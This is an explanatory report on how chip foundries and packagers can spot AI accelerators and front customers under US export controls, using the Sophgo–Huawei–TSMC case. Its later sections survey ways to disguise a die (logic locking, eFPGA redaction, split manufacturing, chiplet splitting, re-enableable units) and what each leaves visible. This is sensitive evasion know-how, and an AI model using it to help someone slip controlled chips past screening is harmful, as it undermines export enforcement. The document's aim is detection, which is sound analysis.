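JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, has also published a version of HBM4 called SPHBM4 for ordinary organic substrates. It uses the same memory dies and has the same bandwidth, but sends the data over 512 wires instead of 2,048, each four times as fast. The contacts are further apart, and the memory needs no interposer. A foundry that searched for 2,048 data connections and microbumps would miss it. An executive at Eliyan, which sells chip-to-chip links, writes in Electronic Design that three such stacks could fit along a 25 mm edge that now holds two.

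SPHBM4 should be the easier of the two changes for foundries to handle. It is a published standard, so a foundry can update its search to match the new interface. It also still counts as HBM under the BIS definition, because a stack that delivers 2 TB/s would have to cover 1,000 mm² to fall outside it. A private link between one designer's processor and its custom memory has no public description that a foundry could use in its search.

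### Who packages the chip

A foundry knows most about a chip when it also packages it. TSMC's CoWoS service, which it uses for the H100, puts processors and HBM on a silicon interposer. The interposer's layout shows where every die sits and how the dies are connected. The memory stacks have to arrive at the packaging plant, so the foundry knows their type, number and manufacturer. It can compare this information with the customer's description and the product's TPP.

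Foundries and OSATs sometimes split the packaging work. The foundry attaches the dies and memory to the interposer, and the OSAT mounts the assembly on its substrate, encloses it and tests it. The foundry loses little information this way, since it has already seen every large component.

If an OSAT does all of the packaging, it and the foundry each see only part of the evidence. The OSAT has the package drawings and handles every die and memory stack, so it can't miss HBM. But it doesn't need the layout files and normally can't search a die for matrix units. The foundry has the layout of its own die and can only infer what will surround it. If the layout includes an HBM PHY, the foundry can infer that the designer planned for HBM. If it includes pads for microbumps, the die will probably sit on an interposer or bridge with at least one other die. The foundry can see those pads in the file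 even if another company adds the bumps.

A foundry learns the least when it ships bare wafers. The customer can store them, split them among several packaging companies or resell them, and can buy the memory separately. Huawei did much of this. According to Patel and colleagues, it stockpiled dies from TSMC, while China acquired 13 million HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. The shortage of HBM later limited Huawei's production more than the supply of dies did, so the memory makers also had important evidence about where accelerators were being assembled.

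A company that makes only the die never has to see the complete product. Tom's Hardware confused the package with the die when, as the first reports appeared in October 2024, it thought Huawei could not have passed off such a complex product as an intermediary's design. Even so, an HBM interface next to large matrix units should have raised questions.

### Adding up the transistors in a package

The information needed to total the transistors in a finished package is spread across several companies. The packager knows how many dies of each type go into the product and whether it contains HBM, and it can measure each die. But only the foundry that made a die can supply the density for the area formula or a transistor count from the layout file.

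The MI300X shows how misleading the individual dies can be. Each compute die is about 115 mm² and made at 5 nanometres, and each input/output die is about 370 mm² and made at 6 nanometres. With the usual estimate of 138 million transistors per square millimetre for the first, and the 7-nanometre figure of 91 million as a low estimate for the second, the formula gives:

- one compute die: 115 × 138 million ≈ 16 billion
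- one input/output die: 370 × 91 million ≈ 34 billion
- the whole package: 8 × 16 billion + 4 × 34 billion ≈ 264 billion

The formula gives a total well above AMD's own count of 153 billion transistors, but both figures are far over the limit of 30 billion. If each die were counted separately, the one that does the computing would be well under the limit, even though the die with almost no arithmetic would exceed it.

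The designer could supply every missing number, but it also has the most reason to lie. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will not accept a count on the word of a designer or an end user. Where the rules still allow a count, BIS accepts one from the foundry if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed destinations. Otherwise the count must come from an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) on BIS's approved list. If neither can confirm the total, the count cannot overcome the presumption that the chip is controlled.

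An honest count can still go out of date, because the foundry ships its wafers before the OSAT builds the package. The designer may later put two dies in each package instead of one, or send some of the wafers to another packager. The foundry and the OSAT could catch this by comparing quantities. If the foundry ships 100,000 working dies for a product that is supposed to have one die per package, the OSAT should finish nearly 100,000 packages. If it reports only 50,000, either each package contains two dies or half the dies have gone somewhere else.

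## Recognizing a front customer: orders, ownership and the Huawei case

By the time a foundry finds that dies are missing, it is too late to stop the diversion. Warning signs appear earlier in the order's size, the payer, the delivery address and the customer's ownership. All of these signs have innocent explanations, and honest start-ups show many of them. The best test of their value is TSMC's work for Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose dies were found in Huawei's AI accelerators in 2024.

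### Quantities, designs and payments

A foundry knows how many dies it ships, and the customer has to use them in some product. Suppose a company with no announced product orders 1,000 wafers a month, each with room for 80 large dies. Even if a third of the dies fail, the company will receive about 640,000 working dies a year, and it could hardly sell that many accelerators without the industry noticing.

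Some large orders have no visible sales behind them for legitimate reasons. Cloud companies design chips for their own data centres and never sell them, a start-up may build up stock before a launch, and a design-service company may order for several clients under its own name. The foundry can ask to see the purchase orders that explain the demand. An honest customer can usually show some, even if it blacks out the prices.

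A foundry can also compare an order with the customer's earlier chips. A company that has only made small dies at 28 nanometres and suddenly orders a 600 mm² die at 7 nanometres is taking on a project that typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs hundreds of engineers. It may have bought another company, hired an experienced team or paid a design-service company to do the work. But genuine newcomers to a process usually make test chips, ask the foundry's engineers for help and revise their masks. A front customer is more likely to arrive with a finished design and struggle to answer questions about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of red flags, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, includes a customer who does not know how a product performs but still wants it.

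Payment can reveal a hidden buyer if that buyer pays the foundry directly. BIS also treats an offer of cash as a red flag when the item is so expensive that buyers would normally finance it. But unusual payments can have ordinary reasons. A parent company or investor may pay a start-up's bills, the company that commissioned a chip may pay in advance to reserve capacity, and customers in a hurry pay extra for faster production. The foundry should be able to match each payer to a contract. A normal payment is weak evidence of honesty, because the hidden buyer can send the money to the front customer first and call it an advance on finished chips.

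### Unpackaged dies, packaging firms and shipping routes

Foundries routinely ship whole wafers to OSATs, so a request for unpackaged dies is weak evidence by itself. The request is more suspicious if the die is very large and has an HBM interface, because few companies can mount such a die beside its memory and the foundry may be one of them. An honest customer may still have the die packaged elsewhere because an OSAT is cheaper or the foundry has no packaging capacity left. TSMC's packaging service for HBM products was badly short of capacity in 2023, so declining to use it would not have looked strange that year.

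The choice of packaging firm is easier to check. If a customer sends dies with HBM interfaces to a firm that has never assembled an HBM product, that firm may be developing a new service or forwarding the dies to someone else. The foundry can ask the firm what it has agreed to build and how many units. A firm that is part of the scheme will lie, so the answer is most reliable when the firm has other large customers and a reputation to protect.

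Wafers are fragile and valuable, and they normally go straight to the plant that will process them next. BIS's red flags include an abnormal shipping route, vague delivery dates, and a final destination that is a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport). Honest companies also use forwarders, often to combine shipments or to hold stock in a tax-free warehouse, but they should still be able to name the plant that will receive the wafers. The foundry can then ask that plant to confirm delivery.

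### Shareholders, parents and managers

Company registers may list a customer's direct shareholders without revealing who controls them. A fund may hold shares for dozens of investors, and a nominee may hold them for someone else under a private agreement. Start-ups often have complicated ownership for ordinary reasons, such as several rounds of venture capital, but hidden control is common enough to worry governments. *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* (Hale, 2026) reports that Taiwan was investigating 166 cases in September 2026.

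Managers and engineers can be better evidence than shareholders, since a front company still needs people who understand the chip. BIS treats it as a red flag if a new customer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain goods. The sign is stronger if the supplier once sold the listed company something similar. But Huawei has trained thousands of chip designers and many have moved to other companies, so one former Huawei engineer at a start-up is weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence if a whole team left Huawei together to join the start-up.

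A listed company's subsidiary is not automatically subject to the same restrictions. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, and would require exporters who know a company has a listed owner to determine the size of that owner's stake. BIS then suspended the rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

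Even with better registers, ownership checks can also miss a front customer, because it does not need to share an owner with the company it buys for. The two can agree that one will order the dies and the other will pay for them.

### US red flags and the vetting form

Several of BIS's red flags closely fit the Huawei case, and BIS added some of them only after the case became public. One from December 2024 covers a new customer who requests an item the supplier designed or modified for a different customer that is now on the Entity List. It clearly applies if someone resubmits an old Huawei die. A redesigned successor is a harder case, because the customer can argue that it is a different item.

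Another red flag is uncertainty about who will ultimately own or use the goods. A supplier of advanced computing products would typically know this, and has to resolve any uncertainty before going ahead. An order through a design-service company could raise this flag even if everyone involved is honest, but the company can resolve it by naming its client.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put many of the same signs into a vetting form in its January 2025 foundry rule. The form has 21 yes-or-no questions in four groups:

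- The first group tests whether the company is real. It covers a missing website, an invalid address, a phone code or web server in the wrong region, an email address without the company's domain, and corporate records that contradict the company's claims about its size.
- In the second, the foundry compares the company's name, address and managers with the US government's combined list of restricted parties.
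- The third covers parents, subsidiaries, beneficial owners and other parties to the order, including whether any of them has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The last deals with the order itself, such as a quantity out of proportion to the company's size, several freight forwarders in third countries, invoices that name other parties, a price above the market rate, and payments from uninvolved companies abroad.

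A "yes" that the foundry cannot resolve counts as a red flag. The form is useful against a careless shell company, but a front customer could prepare for most of the first group of questions in an afternoon by setting up a website, a local phone number and a company email address. Questions about corporate records, managers and quantities are harder to prepare for. The form does not cover die size, the manufacturing process or the packaging firm, so someone could complete it without talking to an engineer.

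Foundries have to complete the Know Your Customer (KYC) vetting form only for "authorised" designers of chips that are, or that foundries must presume to be, controlled under 3A090.a. These designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries that cooperate on export controls, and cannot have an ultimate parent in China. The form was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*. An April rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers until 31 December to apply for approved status. The form would not have applied to Sophgo, which is Chinese and so could not have been an authorised designer.

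No single answer on the form is strong evidence that a customer is a front, but several together can be. In an invented example, one new customer in 200 is a front, and a certain sign appears in 60% of fronts and 10% of honest newcomers. The sign raises the probability of a front from 0.5% to about 3%. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength raises it to 15%, and a third to 52%. Real signs are often related. A company founded last year, for example, is likely to have a sparse website, few employees and no credit history, so the foundry should treat these as little more than one sign.

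### TSMC's checks since November 2026

Front companies worried people in Washington months before the November 2026 rule. In early June, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned that front companies could still order custom chips from foundries for Chinese firms. Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS that month to deal with orders from Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). Lee says the November rule aims to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies in third countries.

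TSMC responded with new internal guidance, which two people familiar with it described to Reuters (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026). Staff must look more closely at where a customer operates, its parent and major shareholders, its packaging provider and its shipping routes. The checks also cover orders through overseas subsidiaries or intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. TSMC has stopped work at 16 nanometres and below for affected Chinese designers unless they obtain a US licence. These designers can generally still use 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

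TSMC has not confirmed the guidance. It told Reuters that it would comply with the rules but does not comment on market rumours. If the account is right, TSMC now checks two things that are not on the BIS form: the packaging provider and a customer's links to companies that order on its behalf. The guidance would have stopped Sophgo immediately because Sophgo is openly Chinese. A locally owned front company in Malaysia or Taiwan would be much harder to catch, and TSMC would have to rely on the size of the order, the packaging firm and the route.

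### The Sophgo orders

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910, a 2019 accelerator, until US restrictions ended the work in 2020. Sophgo began that year as a spin-off from Bitmain, a Chinese maker of Bitcoin-mining chips, according to Clarke in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. Micree Zhan co-founded both companies. Sophgo claimed more than ten research sites in China and operations in Singapore and the United States. It specialised in AI chips for particular tasks such as video analysis, according to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. It was therefore a real chip company with its own products, unlike the shell companies that many of the warning signs describe.

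In an August 2026 letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that Sophgo acted as a front for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, ordering roughly $500 million of wafers as if for its own products. The dollar figure comes from SemiAnalysis. Lennart Heim of the RAND research institute estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they probably went to Huawei, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a similar figure of more than 2.9 million dies.

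The estimates of the money spent and the number of dies are roughly consistent. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size (665 mm²). At around $10,000 for a 7-nanometre wafer, a common estimate, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, or 4 million dies. About 72% of them would have to work to yield 2.9 million, which is plausible for a die this large on a mature process. This agreement only modestly supports the estimates, since SemiAnalysis produced both.

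Sophgo said it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and had complied with US export controls, according to a statement quoted by Clarke. It also gave TSMC a detailed investigation report, which it said proved that it was not involved. Sophgo could in principle have sold the dies to someone who passed them on, but that would not explain how it got a design that fits Huawei's processor. According to TechSpot's account of the Reuters reporting, Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which gave it to TSMC.

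TSMC also reportedly told the US Commerce Department about a customer's order and cancelled it because the chip resembled Huawei's Ascend 910B, the successor to the 910. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly uncovers Huawei's plot to circumvent US export controls* draws this account from the Financial Times and Reuters.

The article does not name the customer, and it appeared in the same weeks of October 2024 as the news about Sophgo. The refused order may have been a separate attempt, in which case TSMC caught one front customer and missed another. It may also have been a later Sophgo order, which TSMC stopped only after shipping a great many dies. In that case, the episode would be much weaker evidence that TSMC's screening worked.

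### Which die the analysts found

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for clients, opened an Ascend 910B in 2024 and found silicon from TSMC. Early reports disagreed about what it had found. Shilov, in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, wrote that Sophgo had ordered a chip "allegedly called the Ascend 910B", which is the name of the whole processor. A commenter on the article argued that the part was only an auxiliary chip, possibly an ordinary Sophgo product that Huawei could have bought on the open market. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a later Reuters story, describes a TSMC die within a multi-chip system.

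The auxiliary-chip theory is very probably wrong. According to heise, TechInsights traced the main chiplet, which contains the AI computing units, to TSMC's N7HPC, a version of its 7-nanometre process for high clock speeds. The House committee's letter calls it a "key compute chiplet", and the later estimates of quantity also concern compute dies. This matters for judging TSMC because an auxiliary die would have had no large arrays of matrix units, so TSMC would have had little reason to suspect an accelerator.

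Reports also differed over who made the 910B, with some earlier ones naming SMIC. Both versions can be true, because SMIC and TSMC each supplied Ascend dies and a teardown identifies only the maker of the die examined.

### What TSMC could see before the teardown

The table lists the main signs TSMC could have used before October 2024, with a judgement of how strongly each pointed to a problem.

| Sign | Was it available to TSMC? | How strong was it? |
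|---|---|---|
| Customer's location | Yes, Sophgo was openly Chinese | Weak, since TSMC had many lawful Chinese customers |
| Customer's business | Yes | Weak, since Sophgo really did design AI chips |
| Die of about 665 mm² at 7 nanometres | Yes, from the first layout | Strong, especially for a company spun off from a maker of small mining chips |
| HBM interface | Almost certainly, in the layout file | Strong together with the die size |
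| Number of wafers | Yes, but only as orders accumulated | Strong by 2024 |
| No packaging order to match | Yes | Moderate, since TSMC's own packaging was in short supply |
| Resemblance to the Ascend 910 | Only if TSMC compared the designs | Strong |
| Listed company or owner | No, Sophgo was not listed and had no publicly known Huawei owner | None |
| Payments and shipping routes | Yes, in TSMC's records | Unknown, because neither company has published them |

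The volume of Sophgo's orders should have become harder to explain over time. Nearly 3 million dies over two years would have made Sophgo one of the world's largest suppliers of accelerators, but it had no well-known product of that kind. By comparison, TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million data-centre graphics chips in 2023. The orders made up only about 0.3% of TSMC's revenue in 2023 and 2024, so senior managers could easily have missed them. Sophgo's connection to Bitmain may also have made large orders look normal, because Bitmain had bought large quantities of advanced wafers from TSMC for years.

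Identity checks on Sophgo would have found almost nothing, because it had a website, offices, engineers and real products, and it did not appear on the Entity List until January 2025. The useful signs were the size of the die, its memory interface and the number of wafers.

### Should TSMC have recognised the design?

One argument against TSMC is that it had made the Ascend 910 and would have had the layout on file, so it was better placed than anyone except Huawei to notice a successor. Patel and colleagues blame poor screening. If the order TSMC refused was a separate one, the refusal also shows that its staff could spot a resemblance.

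But the two dies differed substantially. Huawei gave the original's area as 456 mm² in 2019, so the new die was about 46% larger. TSMC had made the original on a different version of its 7-nanometre process, and Huawei had redesigned the computing cores in between. TSMC would therefore have had to compare netlists instead of shapes, and its contracts may not have allowed it to compare one customer's design with another's.

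An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *US takes a close look at TSMC and Huawei* thought it would be surprising if TSMC had knowingly supplied Huawei, given the legal and political risks and the $6.6 billion it was due to receive from the US government for its Arizona plants. This is a good argument against deliberate collusion but a weaker defence against a charge of negligence. US export law also treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. This matters because the rule that extends US controls to foreign-made chips for Huawei depends on what the seller knew about Huawei's involvement.

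TSMC could have stopped the dies without knowing that Huawei was involved, because a Chinese customer needed a licence for any chip this powerful, whoever had designed it. The Ascend 910C, which has two of these dies, is commonly estimated to perform around 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. One die therefore has a TPP of about 6,200 and a performance density of about 9.4, both well above the 3A090.a limits.

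Sophgo could have given TSMC false performance figures, and the House committee's letter acknowledges that before 2025 a customer could "simply lie" about a chip's specifications. Until November 2023, the control covered only chips that also had fast links to other chips, so understating the speed of those links would have been enough to avoid it. After that, BIS's warning about Chinese customers' products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors should have helped TSMC. The area formula gives 60.5 billion transistors for one die, but it overstated the count for Nvidia's A100 by more than a third. If it overstated this die as much, the true count was about 44 billion, and TSMC could have counted the transistors in the layout file and cleared a single die as below the threshold.

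TSMC therefore has a reasonable defence against the claim that it should have identified Huawei from the layout, but a much weaker one for shipping so many dies of this size to a Chinese company without establishing what they were for. Neither TSMC nor BIS has published what TSMC asked Sophgo or what Sophgo answered, so outsiders can't tell whether TSMC failed to ask or accepted a convincing lie.

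### Teardowns as later detection

A teardown can succeed where checks on the customer fail, because the analyst examines the finished product rather than paperwork. The analyst opens the package, measures the die and compares its fine structure with known manufacturing processes. TechInsights attributed the compute die to TSMC this way. According to heise, TechInsights also found that the packaging closely resembled TSMC's method but suspected it was a Chinese copy, which fits the view that the dies left TSMC unpackaged.

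TechInsights could identify the foundry but not the front customer, because a die doesn't have to carry the name of the company that ordered it. TSMC could identify the customer by matching the die to its production records. According to its annual report, TSMC told US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that one type of customer chip might have gone to a restricted entity. It stopped supplying Sophgo at about the same time.

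By then Huawei had already received almost 3 million dies, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues still expected the stock to last up to nine more months. Teardowns can also miss one of the suppliers when a chip comes from two. If TSMC had made the dies in 40% of the processors on sale, an analyst who opened three at random would have had a 22% chance of finding only dies from SMIC.

Foundries could use the same method earlier. If a customer says its die is for a particular product, the foundry could buy that product a few months after volume production begins and check that the die is inside. A teardown costs very little compared with an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundry couldn't buy chips that a cloud company keeps in its own data centres, so it would have to ask for a visit or a sample. If nobody can produce a finished unit a year after delivery, the foundry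 has good reason to stop shipping.

Huawei may have used other front customers. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also made Huawei's 5-nanometre Kunpeng 930 server processor and, through shell companies, switch chips for Huawei's large AI systems. They published a photograph of the processor but offered less evidence for the switch chips. If they are right, foundries need to screen for more than accelerators. Neither kind of chip needs large matrix units or HBM, so a foundry searching for AI hardware could miss both, and only checks on the customer or a later teardown would reveal Huawei's involvement.

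### The investigation and the possible penalty

The Information first reported on 17 October 2024 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. TSMC said the next day that it followed the law and would act promptly on any potential problem, according to the Taipei Times. Verdict reported that BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. In April 2025, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case.

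The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. If the wafers were worth $500 million, the maximum would be $1 billion, which is close to the reported figure. A fine that large would be severe by past standards. In 2023, Seagate settled with BIS for $300 million, about 27% of the value of the hard drives it had shipped to Huawei (more than $1.1 billion). At the same rate, the fine for $500 million of wafers would be about $136 million.

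BIS had not announced a penalty by August 2026, when the House committee's chairman still described the $1 billion penalty as potential. He said TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. He also asked BIS for a briefing on whether it had found more chips diverted because foundries had not followed the 2025 rule.

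## How a die's purpose can be hidden, and what stays visible

The deception over Huawei's TSMC dies concerned who the customer was, and nothing published about them suggests that anyone had disguised the circuit. A more cautious buyer could also try to disguise the silicon. Public research and rulemaking describe several ways to weaken the signs a foundry relies on: function, size, memory interface and declared performance. Most of these methods are expensive, and each leaves other signs in place.

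Researchers developed logic locking and split manufacturing to protect honest designers from foundries that might copy a design, make extra chips to sell or insert malicious circuits. A foundry that encounters these techniques shouldn't assume the customer is hiding something from regulators. The published experiments test whether a foundry could steal a working design, which is much harder than recognising an accelerator.

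### Locked and camouflaged logic

Logic locking adds gates whose behaviour depends on a secret key. In a simple version, the designer inserts an XOR gate into a wire and connects its second input to one bit of the key. Depending on that bit, the gate either passes the signal unchanged or inverts it. The designer loads the key after manufacture, so the foundry has the complete netlist but doesn't know which of the added gates will invert their signals.

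A 122-bit key has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, too many to try one by one. The SAT attack, which uses a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver, needs far fewer steps. According to *A Comprehensive Test Pattern Generation Approach Exploiting SAT Attack for Logic Locking* (2022), the attacker must have the locked netlist and a working chip. The solver finds an input for which two candidate keys produce different outputs. The attacker gives that input to the working chip, discards every key that gives a different output from the chip's, and repeats this until all the remaining keys produce the same outputs. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (2022) reports that this attack broke the early locking schemes and that researchers have since found attacks on many of their successors.

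Rajarathnam and colleagues tried the attack from a foundry's position. They locked a circuit of 1,410 transistors with keys of 12 to 122 bits, extracted the locked netlists from the layouts and recovered every key in full. The slowest attack took nine seconds. Locking increased the transistor count by 32% to 135%, but these percentages are high only because the circuit was small. The longest key added about 1,900 transistors, which would be negligible in a chip with billions.

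Camouflaged cells look alike under a microscope but perform different functions. They hinder an analyst who photographs a finished chip, but not the foundry, which has the cells in its library.

The SAT attack needs a working chip, which a foundry may not have because the dies are still locked when they leave the factory. It would have to buy a finished product later. *A Novel Topology-Guided Attack and Its Countermeasure Towards Secure Logic Locking* (2020) describes a way to estimate the key from the locked netlist alone. This method succeeded even on c6288, a multiplier used as a test circuit, which defeats the SAT attack. Multipliers are notoriously hard for SAT solvers, so an accelerator may resist the SAT attack better than most chips.

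The foundry doesn't need the key for export control, though. A locked multiplier still has nearly all the gates of an ordinary one, and those gates are next to the same memories. The foundry could count the multipliers and measure the width of their inputs without knowing which signals the key inverts. Locking might confuse an automatic classifier, since even unfamiliar multiplier designs reduced the accuracy of GNN-RE. But an engineer would need to examine only one of the multiplier's thousands of copies.

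### Reconfigurable logic

Redaction hides more than locking does. The designer replaces a block with a small area of programmable logic, called an embedded FPGA. *ARIANNA* (2025) explains that a foundry can recover the fixed blocks but not those the designer has moved into the programmable cells. *Exploring eFPGA-based Redaction for IP Protection* (2021) describes a trade-off between security on one side and area and timing on the other.

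In *NuRedact*, Das, Azar and Kamali (2026) reduced that overhead by using irregular grids tailored to each block, which took as little as one-ninth the area of standard ones. They then tested ten redacted blocks against a version of the SAT attack, assuming that the attacker had a working chip. The attack recovered two tiny adder circuits, one in just over two hours and the other in about eleven. It failed to recover the other eight blocks within their time and memory limits.

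An accelerator hidden entirely in this way would be much larger and slower than a fixed circuit. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, implemented three accelerator designs for image recognition both on an FPGA and as fixed 28-nanometre circuits. The FPGA versions needed 8.7 times as much area on average and were 2.8 to 6.3 times slower. The block that does most of the multiplying had the largest increase in area, at 13 to 31 times.

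If the average area penalty and the speed penalty multiply, an FPGA does 24 to 55 times less work per square millimetre than the same design in fixed logic. The H100's performance density of 19.4 would fall below 1, and even the largest printable die would have a TPP under 700, which is below every 3A090 threshold. Disguising the chip as an FPGA would therefore remove the performance that made it worth hiding. FPGA makers recover some of this performance by adding fixed multipliers, but a foundry can see those in the layout.

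A designer could redact only the control logic. This might protect a trade secret, but it would hardly disguise an accelerator, because the arrays of multipliers would stay visible. It could also add a lot of area. Control logic took up about 2% of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, and general logic typically needs around 40 times as much area in ordinary FPGA cells, so the redacted logic would need an area equal to about 80% of the original die. Tailored grids would need less.

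Reconfigurable logic also gives less protection once the product is on sale. Many FPGAs load their configuration from a separate memory chip. Azriel and colleagues explain that an analyst can read that memory or tap the wires between the two chips while the FPGA starts up. Designers can encrypt the configuration, but researchers have broken several of the schemes used.

### Split manufacturing

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest metal layers, and a second, trusted foundry adds the rest of the wiring. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a proposal two American universities made to DARPA, the US military's research agency, in about 2006. Test chips made this way had almost no manufacturing faults but lost about 5% of their performance.

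The organisational obstacles are greater. The foundries must be willing to work together, and the layers they make must align and meet both foundries' design rules. The designer also has to choose where to split. Standard cells typically use two metal layers and memories use four or five, so a split low enough to hide most of the wiring would require redesigning the memories.

The foundry that makes the transistors can try to guess the missing wires. Layout software places connected gates close together, so a cut wire probably leads to a nearby one. Perez and Pagliarini found that the success of this approach depends heavily on the size of the circuit:

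- The first such attack restored 96% of the hidden connections on average, in circuits of up to about 3,500 gates.
- An improved version restored 17% in a circuit of 94,000 gates.
- No attack restored more than 5.5% in a circuit of 847,000 gates.

A SAT-based attack that used a working chip produced a logically equivalent netlist for every circuit the researchers tried, including the one with 94,000 gates. Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network to predict the connections from the layout alone. When the foundry had only the first metal layer, the network was 1.21 times as accurate as the improved proximity attack and took less than 1% of the time. But they made that comparison on the small circuits, where prediction is easiest.

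Designers can also mislead the attacker by swapping connections in the lower layers and correcting them in the upper ones. This reduced the recovery rate for one small circuit from 94% to zero, with an overall penalty of less than 10% in power, performance and area.

Split manufacturing could therefore protect a large design quite well against copying, but it would be much less useful for disguising an accelerator, because the first foundry still makes every transistor. That foundry can measure the die, add up the memory, count the adders and flip-flops, and find a group of gates that repeats thousands of times. Unless the split is at a very low metal layer, it can also see many of the short wires inside each multiplier. The customer would also have to ask the foundry to stop partway and send unfinished wafers to another manufacturer, which is so rare at advanced nodes that the request would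 invite questions.

### Added general-purpose circuits

A designer can surround matrix units with processor cores, display outputs or network ports to make the floor plan resemble that of another product. AMD's MI300A, a supercomputer chip, combines processor cores with matrix units, and many laptop chips contain both, so such a mixture is not evidence of deceit.

The main drawback of adding circuits to disguise a die is the extra silicon they take up. If they filled half of each die, the same computing power would need about twice as many wafers. Yield would fall less than the extra area suggests, because a defect in an unused circuit need not spoil the chip. The designer could switch the unused circuits off to save power, but would still have to license or design them, connect them and check that they don't interfere with the rest.

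Extra circuits would leave the matrix units the same size. A program that measured only proportions might misclassify the chip, but one that counted multiply-accumulates would get the same total as before. The extra circuits would also add transistors, making the chip more likely to exceed the limit in the foundry rule.

### One large die or several small ones

Regulators have paid particular attention to the splitting of chips. Lee writes that the November 2026 rule targets front companies that divide AI chips to keep transistor counts below the limit. But many honest companies also build products from chiplets, so a small die isn't a sign of evasion.

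The table compares one large accelerator die with four small ones of the same total area, assuming someone later joins the four in one package.

| | One large die | Four small dies |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | A defect can spoil the whole die or force the designer to disable part of it | A defect spoils at most a quarter of the silicon |
| Room for arithmetic | More | Less, because each die needs circuits to communicate with the others |
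| Power and speed | Data stay on the die | Data that cross between dies take more energy and arrive later |
| Design effort | One very large layout | A smaller layout, but harder packaging and testing |
| The foundry's view | A large die full of matrix units | A small die full of matrix units, with wide links at its edges |
| The packager's view | One die, with its memory | Four dies, dense wiring between them and probably the same memory |

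Splitting a design across several dies can save money. AMD estimated that its first Epyc server processor, which has four dies, used about 10% more silicon than a single-die version would have, but cost about 40% less to make because small dies are less likely to contain defects. An accelerator might save less, since its parts exchange more data than the cores of a server processor do. Even so, splitting has a strong commercial justification, unlike most of these techniques.

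Splitting an accelerator into four smaller dies weakens only the evidence from size. Each small die has nearly the same performance density as the large one, and its matrix units are just as easy to recognise. The links at its edges have far more capacity than a small stand-alone chip would need, while a phone processor of similar size has connections for a camera, a display and a radio. The customer must also order four times as many dies for the same number of products.

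A buyer could keep the dies in separate packages and connect them over a circuit board. The packager would then see nothing unusual in any one package, but the connections would be slower and use more energy. The density condition in 3A090 would still cover many such dies.

Designers can also use the wiring between dies to conceal how a system works. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes putting the connections between chiplets in the interposer, so that the foundries making the chiplets never have the full netlist. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) notes that stacking lets a designer divide a system into many parts, whereas ordinary split manufacturing allows only two. Both approaches limit what each foundry knows, but they don't limit what the packager sees.

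### Memory interfaces on another die

Designers already move HBM interfaces off the compute die for ordinary reasons, so doing it as a disguise may add little more than a second die and a slight delay in memory access. In principle, that second die could be an active interposer, which contains transistors as well as wiring. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* describes active interposers that a trusted plant could make at an older node and that carry, monitor and control all communication between chiplets.

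The compute die still needs very high-capacity links, which rules out most small or slow products, and the packager still handles the memory stacks. A design without HBM has no stacks to find, but the designer must then accept lower bandwidth or spread a large model over many more chips. The multiplier arrays remain visible in either case.

### Units that can be switched back on

Declared performance is the easiest sign to weaken. Nvidia's H20 is an honest example of a chip sold with most of its performance disabled. A dishonest designer could declare a similar restriction and later remove it. This would need almost no extra silicon and wouldn't affect yield, and the buyer would eventually get the full speed.

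How easily someone can undo a restriction depends on how the designer imposed it. A burnt fuse is normally permanent, while a limit in firmware or a driver may be removable. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners could bypass later versions of the limiter. Units that a customer can enable after purchase also have legitimate uses, as in Intel server processors sold with features that customers can pay to activate later.

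A foundry can calculate the die's maximum TPP from the layout, and it can also examine the power supply. A chip that will always run at a third of its possible speed doesn't need wiring and contacts that can carry the current for full speed. A designer who includes them may be planning a faster product with the same die. This is common and lawful, but the foundry could reasonably ask about that product.

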